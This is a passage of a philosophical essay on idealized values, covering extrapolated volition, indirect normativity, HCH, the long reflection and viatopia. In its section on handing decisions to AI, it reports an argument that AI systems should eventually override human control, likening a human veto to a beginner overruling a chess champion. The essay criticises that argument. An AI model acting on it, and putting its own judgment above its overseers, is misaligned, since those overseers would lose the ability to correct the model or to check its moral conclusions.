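The system is supposed to act only where people's improved wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Unlike a majority vote, this takes into account how strong and clear each preference is. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. He gives no formula for weighing strength and clarity against numbers.

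He also wanted objections to count for more than requests, especially at long distances. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but perhaps a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. This seems sensible, because a mistaken veto is usually easier to correct than a mistaken command. But it won't help with the second transplant, because refusing may be as irreversible as accepting.

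When people's wishes diverge because humanity has not yet made a decision, the system should leave the options open. If the predictions are too chaotic overall, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense.

He had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes depend on mistakes about facts, and the wishes of groups that hate each other tend to cancel out, while those of people who wish everyone well, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Freivogel's simulated agents contradicted one another less often once they reached equilibrium, which gives this modest support. Real people would probably come to agree on only some things, but that might be enough for a short list of shared vetoes.

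Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about fixing these rules in advance. If the starting procedure requires compromise on everything, people may have to compromise on whether to keep requiring compromise. He decided that the starting procedure should mainly work out which procedure humanity would prefer, and then give way to it. He rejected giving each person her own separately extrapolated wish, because separate individuals would have no way to change the rules governing how they interact. Under a collective procedure, humanity could still choose to switch to an individual one.

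Without a check, a disastrous error in the prediction could go unnoticed, but a person checking it might reject an improvement because it seems shocking. Americans in 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have found much of it shocking, including some of its moral progress, and a good future might shock us too. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would examine the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This limits the judge's power to rewrite the future, though the judge could still veto a good one.

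### The later version

Arbital's version lists three improvements: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with better self-control. It no longer lists having grown up together, so it puts less emphasis on how people would influence one another. It also recommends against using the proposal for a first attempt at advanced AI. It advises developers to start with a system that carries out limited tasks, and to turn to humanity's extrapolated wishes only once they can reliably give a machine very complicated goals.

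The restatement treats incoherence as less of a problem. If people would agree that they don't want a machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the system should protect them and leave the toppings alone. If they don't seem to agree even about survival, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly. They can try again, but not a dozen times, since by then a version would probably pass only because they had missed its flaws.

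Individuals can be incoherent too. Arbital describes someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings (onions, pineapple and mushrooms). The system could offer all three at once, find out which one the person would enjoy most, let them choose, or predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If that prediction depended on how someone explained the problem, the system should use one of the other options instead. These options are reasonable for a pizza but less satisfactory for the mother. She may have to choose between what she would pick now, what she would be happiest with later and what she would say after a particular explanation, each of which gives weight to a different part of her.

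Another difficulty is whose wishes to include. Both versions start with all living humans. Arbital argues that if animals deserve protection, extrapolated humans can decide to protect them, whereas including animals' own extrapolated wishes from the start might bring in preferences that nearly everyone would regret. It also argues, more politically, that living people can object to the project and that "everyone alive" is a simple group for them to agree on.

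A reader's comment on the page disputes this. One person might prefer to count everyone who has ever lived, another every creature whose wishes the system can extrapolate, and a rich person might want weights based on present influence. Giving everyone equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The objection is a good one because, even if equal weight for the living is the fairest rule, the designers have to make that judgment before the system predicts anything.

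Even perfectly extrapolated people might not be kind. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that 80% of humanity might be selfish "bastards" who would, for instance, let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He decided against using a bill of rights to prevent this because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. The later version adds a yes-or-no vote on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote is no, the system repeats the process without the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. A second vote follows, and if it is also no, the system shuts down. This check gives special power to the people who built the system, which Yudkowsky had originally tried hard to avoid.

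Arbital also relied on Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which representatives of different views bargain and can spend most of their influence on what matters most to them. A small group that cares strongly about animals could then prevail over a majority that hardly cares. But Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw in the original model, where each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Rate a heaven at 1, nothing at all at 0 and a hell at −100. Even if every other member would create a heaven, the others' expected value from failing to agree is

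0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The others would rather have nothing than a hell, so the 1% could demand the entire future in exchange for not creating one. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out the proposal.

### One person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define an idealized person's goals with mathematical precision. He offered the definition as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

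The definition has four parts:

1. H is a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, which a search picks out because it explains detailed recordings of that brain.
2. T is an idealized computer with unlimited resources.
3. In a simulated setting, H uses T for as long as she needs to work out what to value.
4. U is the utility function she eventually produces, and an AI system tries to maximize it.

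A utility function usually assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the discussion below his summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explains that the person would probably output a single number instead. She could use T to simulate the AI system, see what it did and base the number on that. The AI system would then have a reason to do what she would approve of.

Nobody would have to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. We can know some things about that number without calculating it. Similarly, an AI system might infer that the person would disapprove of torture without simulating a thousand years of her thinking.

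One reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* found a problem with this hope. Suppose the definition replaced the brain recordings with a scrambled code that only an enormous search could break. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we would still expect her to condemn torture, but the AI system could not learn this from the definition without breaking the code. Christiano had suggested that the system could borrow the models people have of one another, or ask them. The reader replied that it would first need a usable model of a human, and that it was unclear what it could ask if nobody had defined "torture" for it. Christiano later called the difficulty of reasoning about such an abstract definition a basic concern, and tried to define values through people living in the real world under an AI system's protection.

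Even a perfect prediction could be a bad guide, depending on what happens to the simulated person. Another reader suggested that someone shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that she would have unlimited computing power, so she could first make herself a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues. But this would also give her more ways to go wrong. Small early choices about her surroundings could greatly affect what she later values, and she might put off the question forever to enjoy artificial pleasures. If she were the girl's mother, she might begin by re-creating her daughter in good health, and eventually lose interest in the girl in the hospital.

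She might also realize that she exists only in a hypothetical situation. Christiano said he would change his mind in her place about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter pointed out that if her values are partly selfish, she might direct the AI system to serve her simulated self instead of the living person. These are serious problems for the definition because her situation differs so much from the original person's that even conclusions that are right for her may be wrong for the person whose values she was supposed to clarify.

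The idealized self may also inherit the original person's unwillingness to reflect. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes Christiano's design for assuming less about metaethics than a rival design, but worries that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games around them, and that some of these games make people want to freeze their views. A person who wants that might use her unlimited computer to defend whatever she already believed.

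Predicting a person's wishes raises a moral problem if a sufficiently accurate model of that person is conscious. Yudkowsky suggested using less detailed models, which might predict the views of a whole population better than they predict those of any individual. For example, the system might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal. That would be little use to the mother, who needs to know what she herself would conclude.

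### Many copies thinking briefly

Christiano later proposed a process in which nobody has to think for centuries. In a forerunner of the idea, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines using a powerful prediction algorithm to find the right answer to any question, or at least a very good one. He called the later version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose the mother has a day to consider the transplant and a machine that answers her questions. She might ask it how much her daughter would suffer, or whether a short life can be a good one. The machine answers as she would after spending a day on that question with the same machine. Each imagined copy of her can therefore consult more copies, forming a tree. If every copy asks ten questions, three levels contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 copies. Christiano considered this his best precise specification of a person's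 "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had many problems. Many short periods of thought may not add up to one long one. The copies also have little time to learn from experience, and Michelle could not have discovered that she cared about trees by spending a day asking herself about them.

### Taking small steps

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay about idealized selves, Christiano agreed that what an idealized self would approve of is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't really work as a definition of it. He thought the guide was most useful to people who are too busy competing or avoiding a catastrophe to work out their values directly. They could imagine a version of themselves without those pressures and let it decide how to improve itself further, with each version approving the next small step.

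The mother might first defer to herself after a week of proper sleep. That rested self could then decide whether to defer to a version of her who had also talked to families whose children had second transplants, and so on. Yudkowsky described a similar sequence, in which we ask how we would define wisdom if we knew more, and then let that slightly wiser self revise the definition. We need these steps because we can't define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser.

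This is safer than relying on approval afterward, which brainwashing can also produce. Each version of the person in the sequence has to approve the next change before it happens, while still able to understand what the next version will be like. The altruist would not agree to read the egoist novel if he knew its effect, but he might agree to read ten books that each made him only slightly more selfish.

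Small errors can also accumulate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of losing something she would have been right to keep, she has about a 90% chance of keeping everything through ten steps but only a 37% chance through a hundred. The case for small steps is therefore strongest when there are few of them and they fix obvious problems, such as exhaustion. Christiano thought the simple version would quickly lose its value once people had dealt with the most urgent problems. They would then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually about what is good.

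He also conceded that even steps that seem simple involve value judgments. A person has conflicting desires and ways of being, and different improvements may strengthen different ones. A week of rest might make the mother more patient with the doctors and less determined to fight them. She may reasonably trust the rested version of herself more, but doing so already involves a judgment about how much her determination should count.

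Yudkowsky gave another reason not to rely too heavily on such predictions. He thought people should work out their own philosophies, because the system can only extend the ways of thinking they already have. If the mother settled every doubt by asking what her idealized self would say, she might eventually have no other way of thinking for the system to extend.

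## Reflection by a whole society

Some philosophers think all of humanity should reflect together on what to value before anyone makes an irreversible choice. They prefer this to having a machine predict what people would conclude.

### Safety first, then reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill described this "long reflection" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). He began with past moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad, and a civilization that settled other stars before finding these mistakes would spread them.

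*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements by MacAskill and passages from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. In their plan, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes almost to zero. It then keeps as many options open as possible while people debate what is worth pursuing, and only afterward commits to a particular future. MacAskill imagined 10 billion people working on the question for 10,000 years. If humanity could last a billion years, that is like spending seven hours of an 80-year life deciding what to do with the rest.

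People who disagree about morality could still support the plan, because it requires few commitments in advance. MacAskill thought that greater intelligence, knowledge, empathy and cooperation would be good on almost any moral view. If some disagreements remained, one part of civilization might pursue art and another pure bliss.

Ord wanted the rest of life to continue during the reflection. He compared it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields continued for centuries. People could act without a final answer, but they would need to be confident of the broad shape of their goal before each step that might be irreversible. Ord also proposed keeping lock-in to a minimum. Extinction would close off every other option, so in case people someday found a good reason to choose it, he suggested delaying their ability to do so or requiring a large supermajority.

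Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks people rely too much on the prospect of such reflection. People who would deliberate for centuries and change course when they found a mistake are the least likely to cause a disaster. Someone whose main concern is preventing enormous suffering has more to fear from futures where such people never gain control. This is a good reason not to postpone every moral question, but it isn't a reason against trying to bring the careful people to power.

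### The power needed to wait

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the waiting itself in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that small local choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. For example, the world's cities were rebuilt around the car, though nobody ever voted for that. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government with far more intrusive powers than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would require. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

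Ord calls this a straw man. In the discussion of Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or spreading through the galaxy, until people could either show that the risk was low or unavoidable, or find a safer way.

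This answers the complaint about a static world, and Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. It is a weaker answer to his worry about power. One participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks people can delay a technology that is expensive and benefits nobody in particular, but not one that people have strong selfish reasons to want. He doubts that any society would fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding treatments that let people live past 120. If he is right, settling distant galaxies would be easy to delay and superintelligence very hard, so the authorities would need the most power over one of the technologies Ord most wants to delay.

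MichaelA replies that any civilization safe enough to begin the reflection will probably have found ways to stop dangerous acts by individuals and states. That may be true, but according to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, Hanson and Felix Stocker argue that reaching safety would itself require the large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds that the reflection was supposed to inform.

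Ord partly concedes this. He accepts that the best way to avoid lock-in may require locking in a few constraints, and suggests making even those very hard to change rather than permanent, as constitutions do. This seems the right compromise, but it doesn't remove Hanson's last worry. Requiring a large supermajority for change makes a disastrous step harder to take, but it also lets a minority block a good one. If the constraints expired unless people renewed them every fifty years, a minority would have less power to block good changes, but disastrous ones would be easier to make.

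### A way station without an agreed destination

MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal, viatopia. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, defines it as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. He compares humanity to lost hikers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

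MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most past utopias now look terrible. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once.

MacAskill describes a good way station by adapting John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for steering well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and organizing debate so that better arguments win.

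People could agree on most of this list without agreeing on a destination. But the items can conflict, and they aren't ranked. MacAskill criticizes protopians for being unable to say whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. Viatopians who want both wealth and safety still have to weigh one against the other, and how they do so will depend partly on their values. MacAskill calls the list provisional, so he may say more later about how to choose.

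### How long it would take

MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in one 2018 interview and a million in another. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)" in 2020. He now thinks thousands of years would be ideal and millions would be the upper limit, beyond which we would lose an appreciable part of the future to the delay. *Viatopia*, by contrast, is about the transition to superintelligence, and Forethought has suggested that reflection might not take long with so much machine intelligence. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that people in the field now seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months.

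Part of the disagreement is about when the reflection happens. Ord says he pictured it happening before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill did too, though MacAskill's 2018 description already included "vast intelligence compared to what we have now." If people postpone superintelligence until they have finished reflecting, they can't use it to finish sooner.

Torges divides reflection into learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs, and becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides. He thinks AI would shorten only the learning. AI can produce evidence and arguments very quickly, and people who don't have time to follow them can defer to it, as they already defer to experts. But suppose an AI system simulates a man's future and predicts that after enough reflection he would value a certain crystalline structure above everything else. Hearing this doesn't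 make him value it, because he hasn't had the experiences that would change his values. Another simulation, using a different method of reflection, might predict that he would come to see the world as already perfect. He would then have to choose which simulation to trust, and the AI system could not make that choice for him.

Torges also considers a simple forecast of what the man will choose. Hearing the forecast influences his choice, so it has to remain true after he hears it. If it does, it either tells him what he would have chosen anyway or causes the choice. Torges concludes that neither speeds up the man's reflection, and that AI can help with becoming only as a teacher, friend or artist might, at the pace of a human life.

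The claim about pace is too strong. The chatbot experiments by Lyu, Teng and their colleagues suggest that AI can change values quickly, though not necessarily for the better. It may take years to find out whether a change was an improvement, for instance by living with it and seeing whether it survives other people's objections.

People can also act on a value before they hold it. The sick girl's mother could follow a prediction of what she would decide after ten years of thought, without first doing that thinking. Torges would rightly say that she still has to choose which prediction to trust, but that choice need not take ten years.

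His argument also depends on each person having to make the journey for himself. Nobody could do that in a reflection that lasted 10,000 years, because more than 300 generations would pass and the people who reached the conclusions would be distant descendants of those who began. If it's acceptable for descendants to complete the journey, it is less clear why fast simulated people could not do so in a few months, provided that they were conscious and society counted them as members. Present-day people might reject either group's conclusions as alien, but they would still be alive to object to those of the simulated people.

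### Who does the reflecting

When a reader asked how 10 billion people could all take part in the reflection, MichaelA answered that most might contribute indirectly, by keeping the economy going. Arden Koehler asked Ord in an interview whether the reflection would simply turn into politics. Ord agreed that current political debate falls far short of what the reflection would require. It would need to reach a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. Deliberative polls such as "America in One Room" suggest that ordinary voters can do better than current political debate, at least in small groups with facilitators.

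Ord would not create a formal institution for the task. He says that moral improvement over the last three thousand years has come from a messy combination of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and that a fixed procedure might get stuck. A commenter on Dai's essay credits moral progress to large numbers of people with different blind spots who correct one another. This is a strong reason to include many people, but without formal rules, nobody is responsible for preventing the rich or the persuasive from dominating the process.

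MacAskill has also considered giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He thought this would probably turn out fairly well, but that many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. He wanted AI systems to offer arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people made the judgments, and he wanted any transfer of decisions to AI to be gradual. In 2018 he said it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell obedient machines to work out what is right and do it.

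### Handing decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, has defended something close to what MacAskill called reckless. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. It adds that these systems should keep revising their values in response to moral arguments, since otherwise they might make the moral errors of the 21st century permanent.

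On this view, human control with AI advice would not be enough, because people would ignore the advice they most needed. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it, including some of the students Schwitzgebel and colleagues studied. If AI systems discovered that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, most voters might not care. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over wiser machines to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

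The essay sets six conditions for a handoff.

| Condition | What people should see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, from their behavior when they could get away with misbehaving or from study of their internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and philosophers' judgment that the systems surpass the best humans |
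| No lock-in | Willingness to keep changing their values as they learn |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority before they take over most decisions |
| Testing | Success in low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period of advising people on high-stakes ones |

If objective moral truths exist, the systems should follow them. If not, they should act as a parliament would if its seats were divided in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For instance, half the seats might go to people who want the greatest total welfare. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible future, and that a future nobody guided by moral aims would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise. The argument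 depends heavily on these guesses. If ordinary human control would already achieve half the value of the best possible future, a handoff would have much less to gain and just as much to lose.

Humans could keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which would protect people who would dislike the result. Governments could guard against power grabs by requiring models from several rival companies to agree on a plan. That would help against a company promoting its own interests, but less against mistakes that all the models had learned from similar training. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes making an early handoff reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

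The main difficulty is that nobody can check a moral conclusion the way anyone can see that Carlsen wins his chess games. In the sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and calls this the biggest part of the challenge. Philosophers can judge the systems only while they can follow the systems' reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog would ask the systems whether they had found objective truths or just views they liked, but their answer would be only as good as their aptitude for philosophy, which is what people were trying to test. Until someone solves this problem, there is a much better case for giving AI systems an advisory role than for giving them the final decision.

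### Philosophy that humans would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will face situations unlike any in their training, and will have to decide how ideas such as harm or consent apply there. He likens this to the search for reflective equilibrium, and wants AI systems to do it in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". This is a lower standard than having motivations good enough for a dictator of the universe, which he doesn't think AI systems need.

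He separates the ability to do this from the disposition to do it. He thinks sufficiently advanced systems will probably gain the ability by default, so he worries more about the disposition. A system might correctly predict how thoughtful people would extend the idea of consent to simulated minds, but still extend it differently itself. Training it to do better is hard because people find it difficult to evaluate philosophy, especially ethics.

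His standard suits an anti-realist because it doesn't assume that one way of extending a concept is objectively correct. But it raises the question of which reflection counts again, because if people would endorse different extensions depending on how they reflected, a system could do human-like philosophy in several incompatible ways.

Dai doubts that humans are fit to set the standard. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* he argues that more time to think would not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy and don't realize it. He says that every major moral theory has serious problems and that people are easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible arguments. He also says that much of morality is a status game in which careful thought often lowers a person's standing. Someone who admits doubts about a cause her friends support may lose their respect even if the doubts are sound.

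If Dai is right, AI systems that learned from human approval could learn these faults too. In a 2026 interview on Forethought's podcast, he discusses whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its abilities in mathematics, science and programming, and whether people need to understand what good philosophy is, a subject he calls metaphilosophy, before they can trust AI with questions about the distant future.

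He cites the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a case of people trying to do the most good while overrating their own judgment, but one commenter sees it as a case of fraud and bad incentives. The same commenter warns that status motivates many people to do anything at all, so removing it might leave them less willing to act well. Ord is sympathetic to Dai's list but isn't sure what it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy, since there is no obvious standard for comparison.

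Dai and Ord agree that moral progress over thousands of years gives some hope, though Dai finds that progress mysterious. But Ord would secure humanity against catastrophe before reflecting, whereas Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has corrected most of its faults, because overconfident people might end the reflection early or steer it into a dead end. Ord expects such problems to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. That was plausible for most of history, but it's less plausible if AI systems can change millions of people's beliefs within a few weeks.

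### Whether societies would agree

In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he said, he would become more doubtful that one exists. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether another thousand years of change might undo the abolition of slavery and the rise of democracy, if these were partly luck. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because many forces shape what people believe.

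By 2025 MacAskill was more doubtful about convergence. In the essay series *Better Futures*, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that much of today's agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth, and that this agreement may disappear once technology lets people pursue exactly what they want. If there are moral facts, people may learn them and still not be moved to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Freivogel's simulated agents often reached different positions from the same arguments, which also casts doubt on convergence.

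AI might not help a society work out what to value. A Forethought podcast on handing decisions to AI discusses why intelligent systems won't necessarily converge on good values, and how people might select against conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre.

Without convergence, a society has to compromise, and the form of the compromise can matter a great deal. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of two theories about population. Totalists want the greatest sum of welfare. Critical-level theorists think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose that level is 5, and that the available resources could support any of the populations below.

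| Use of the resources | Value to a totalist (billions) | Value to a critical-level theorist (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion people with welfare 1 | **1,000** | −4,000 |
| 10 billion people with welfare 80 | 800 | **750** |
| Half the resources for each of these | 900 | −1,625 |
| 150 billion people with welfare 6.5 | 975 | 225 |

The critical-level theorist would prefer an empty universe to a seemingly fair equal division, because she regards the people in the totalist's half as a vast loss. Both would do better with the 150 billion people, though neither would have chosen that option alone. They would find it only if they compared their values in some detail before dividing anything. The totalist would also have to need her agreement, since he could get 1,000 if he were powerful enough to decide by himself.

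## Whether value revision can follow an algorithm

Ord would not give the long reflection a fixed procedure, because he thinks such a procedure might get stuck. Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to describe reflection precisely enough for a machine to predict its result. They could fully succeed only if working out what to value can follow an algorithm, a list of steps that someone can carry out without using judgment.

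Long division is an algorithm. People can write down its steps before they know which numbers they will divide, it ends, everyone who makes no mistakes gets the same answer, and someone with a calculator can learn the answer without doing the steps. Value revision might have only some of these features. For instance, the model of reflective equilibrium that Beisbart and colleagues built has fixed rules and always ends, but where it ends can depend on how the agent breaks a tie. There are therefore four separate questions about value revision: whether anyone can write the procedure down in advance, whether it ends, whether different routes lead to the same result, and whether anyone can predict that result.

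### Choosing the procedure

It is easy to write down a procedure for revising values, such as "adopt the values of your oldest neighbor", but hard to justify following one procedure rather than another. Idealizing subjectivists can't choose the most accurate procedure, because they don't believe there is an independent truth about value to measure accuracy against. Carlsmith considers three other ways they could choose and finds problems with all of them.

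One could look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever each person's attitudes. The most natural candidate is to ask what a person would value if fully informed, but even this may impose a concern for the truth on someone who lacks it. Carlsmith imagines a person with little interest in the truth, who would use any opportunity to stop inquiring and lock in false beliefs. It isn't clear why this person's idealized self should have to be fully informed.

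Full information also leaves many details open, such as how much a preference for simple principles should count against common sense. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Beckstead's suggestion to borrow the standards of reasoning that work in subjects with right answers, like physics. Scientists have reason to prefer simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple. But that is no reason to prefer simple values unless there is also a truth about values that tends to be simple. Only a moral realist could make that assumption, so Beckstead's suggestion doesn't help anti-realists, who need it most.

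A person could instead use whatever procedure she now favors. This fits the subjectivist idea that the standards should be her own, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about values. The sick girl's mother might trust her calm judgment on some days and her feelings at the bedside on others. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting rule and decides to choose one by voting under the best rule. He thinks some people hope they already have an implicit plan for working out their values, which a computer would only need to run. But how someone chooses to reflect might vary with the weather, her breakfast or the books she has read. Treating some of those choices as her plan and the rest as mistakes would take a lot of interpretation.

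Even if the mother clearly favors one procedure, following it strictly would protect it from criticism. Suppose she decides to adopt whichever principle fits her judgments best, and finds that it forbids her to care more about her daughter than about other people's children. Instead of accepting this, she can take it as a sign that something is wrong with her method. Carlsmith describes this as a kind of "meta-reflective equilibrium". If her present attitudes toward procedures were the final authority, she could never correct them in this way.

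The remaining option is circular, since she can't consult her idealized attitudes until she has decided how to idealize herself. A test that accepts any procedure she would endorse after going through it is far too easy to pass. She may think about the transplant calmly and conclude that people should make such decisions calmly, or think about it in tears at the bedside and conclude that anyone who can stay calm has not understood what is at stake. Brainwashing can pass too. Carlsmith says that if he could brainwash someone into wanting only to make paperclips, he could probably also get them to regard the process as "seeing the light".

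Christiano's small steps avoid this problem by requiring approval beforehand, but they raise the question of how carefully to check each step. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies would endorse every step after thinking for as long. He then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more copies to check the checkers. He pictures copies who can't act until their supervisors arrive, when more supervisors could always be added. No number of checks is the right one, because any check might contain a mistake that a further check would catch.

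The regress, like Sobel's objection about comparing whole lives, is a bigger problem for the theory than for the practice. Someone who only wants better values than she has now can stop when another check seems unlikely to change anything important, though she has to judge when that is, because no further check can settle it.

Carlsmith makes a related point using the toy rule that a person should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, following the rule means doing whatever she would do in her present situation, which is what she is trying to decide. She can leave this circle only by making a choice. Carlsmith thinks such choices create a standard instead of conforming to one, and he compares this view to existentialism. He admits that he has not worked out what makes them better than arbitrary picks. If he is right, someone can write down most of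 a procedure in advance, but some steps will have to be "now decide", which requires judgment.

### Copying a method nobody can state

People might already have a good method of reflection even though no one can put it into words. Dai has spent years looking for one. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he writes that an interest in science at age ten led him to ask how science works, then to probability theory, then to decision theory, and at about 35 to ask what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy. Ten years later, he was making little progress on that question by himself.

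One commenter suspects that there is no correct method to find and that people "are just making up random stuff", much as there are no correct preferences. He also says that building a company and arguing with people taught him more about his own values than reading and thinking had, as Dewey would have expected. Dai accepts that there may be no correct method. Another commenter adds that in that case people can't simply leave the matter to AI systems, and should agree on which approaches they endorse before delegating to anything smarter than themselves. This seems right, because although an AI system could discover a correct method if one existed, someone has to choose if there is none, and leaving the choice to the system would itself be a choice of method.

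A machine might also learn the method from examples without anyone understanding it. Dai's earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why this would be hard. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to them. He thinks a machine could perhaps learn to evaluate arguments. But there are few examples of people coming up with important new ideas, and the gradual changes in how a person thinks happen inside her head, where nobody can record them.

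A commenter on that essay suggests building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with samples of human reasoning that were not used to build them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. Dai replies that there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would know to test the models on them. His worry is reasonable, because new moral problems keep appearing. Someone testing a model of moral reasoning in 1800 would not have thought to test it on stem cell transplants.

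### Whether the process ends

Dai thinks philosophy is in one sense the opposite of mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy there are always new arguments and counterarguments, and perhaps no number of rounds would settle every question.

He compares philosophy to an imaginary computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary algorithm, which produces its answer and stops, Schmidhuber's machine may run forever and can change what it has already written. It solves a problem if it changes its answer only a finite number of times and the last answer is right. E. Mark Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam each studied the same idea, now known as computation in the limit, in 1965.

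The standard example is the problem of telling whether a computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A procedure that is allowed to change its answer can:

1. Write down "it never stops".
2. Run the program.
3. If the program stops, cross out the answer and write "it stops".

The procedure changes its answer at most once for each program, and the last answer it writes is always right. But while the program is still running, nobody following the procedure can tell whether "it never stops" is the final answer or will change later.

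Reflection on values may be similar. A woman who has believed for forty years that she should keep her promises even when breaking them would do more good can't tell whether this is her final view or whether an argument she hears next week will change it. The computer program's answer can change only once, so after a change it must be final. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how many times people revise a moral view. If the limit were known to be five, someone who had revised a view five times would know it was final.

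A person who reaches reflective equilibrium may still have to revise her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an equilibrium need not be stable. She may have to start again when she hears of a case she had never considered.

The girl's mother might also never settle on an answer. She could go back and forth indefinitely between giving her daughter more time and sparing her pain, without ever being able to tell whether she was about to settle. A moral realist would say there was a right answer she failed to reach. If her values are instead whatever her reflection settles on, they would be under-defined on this question.

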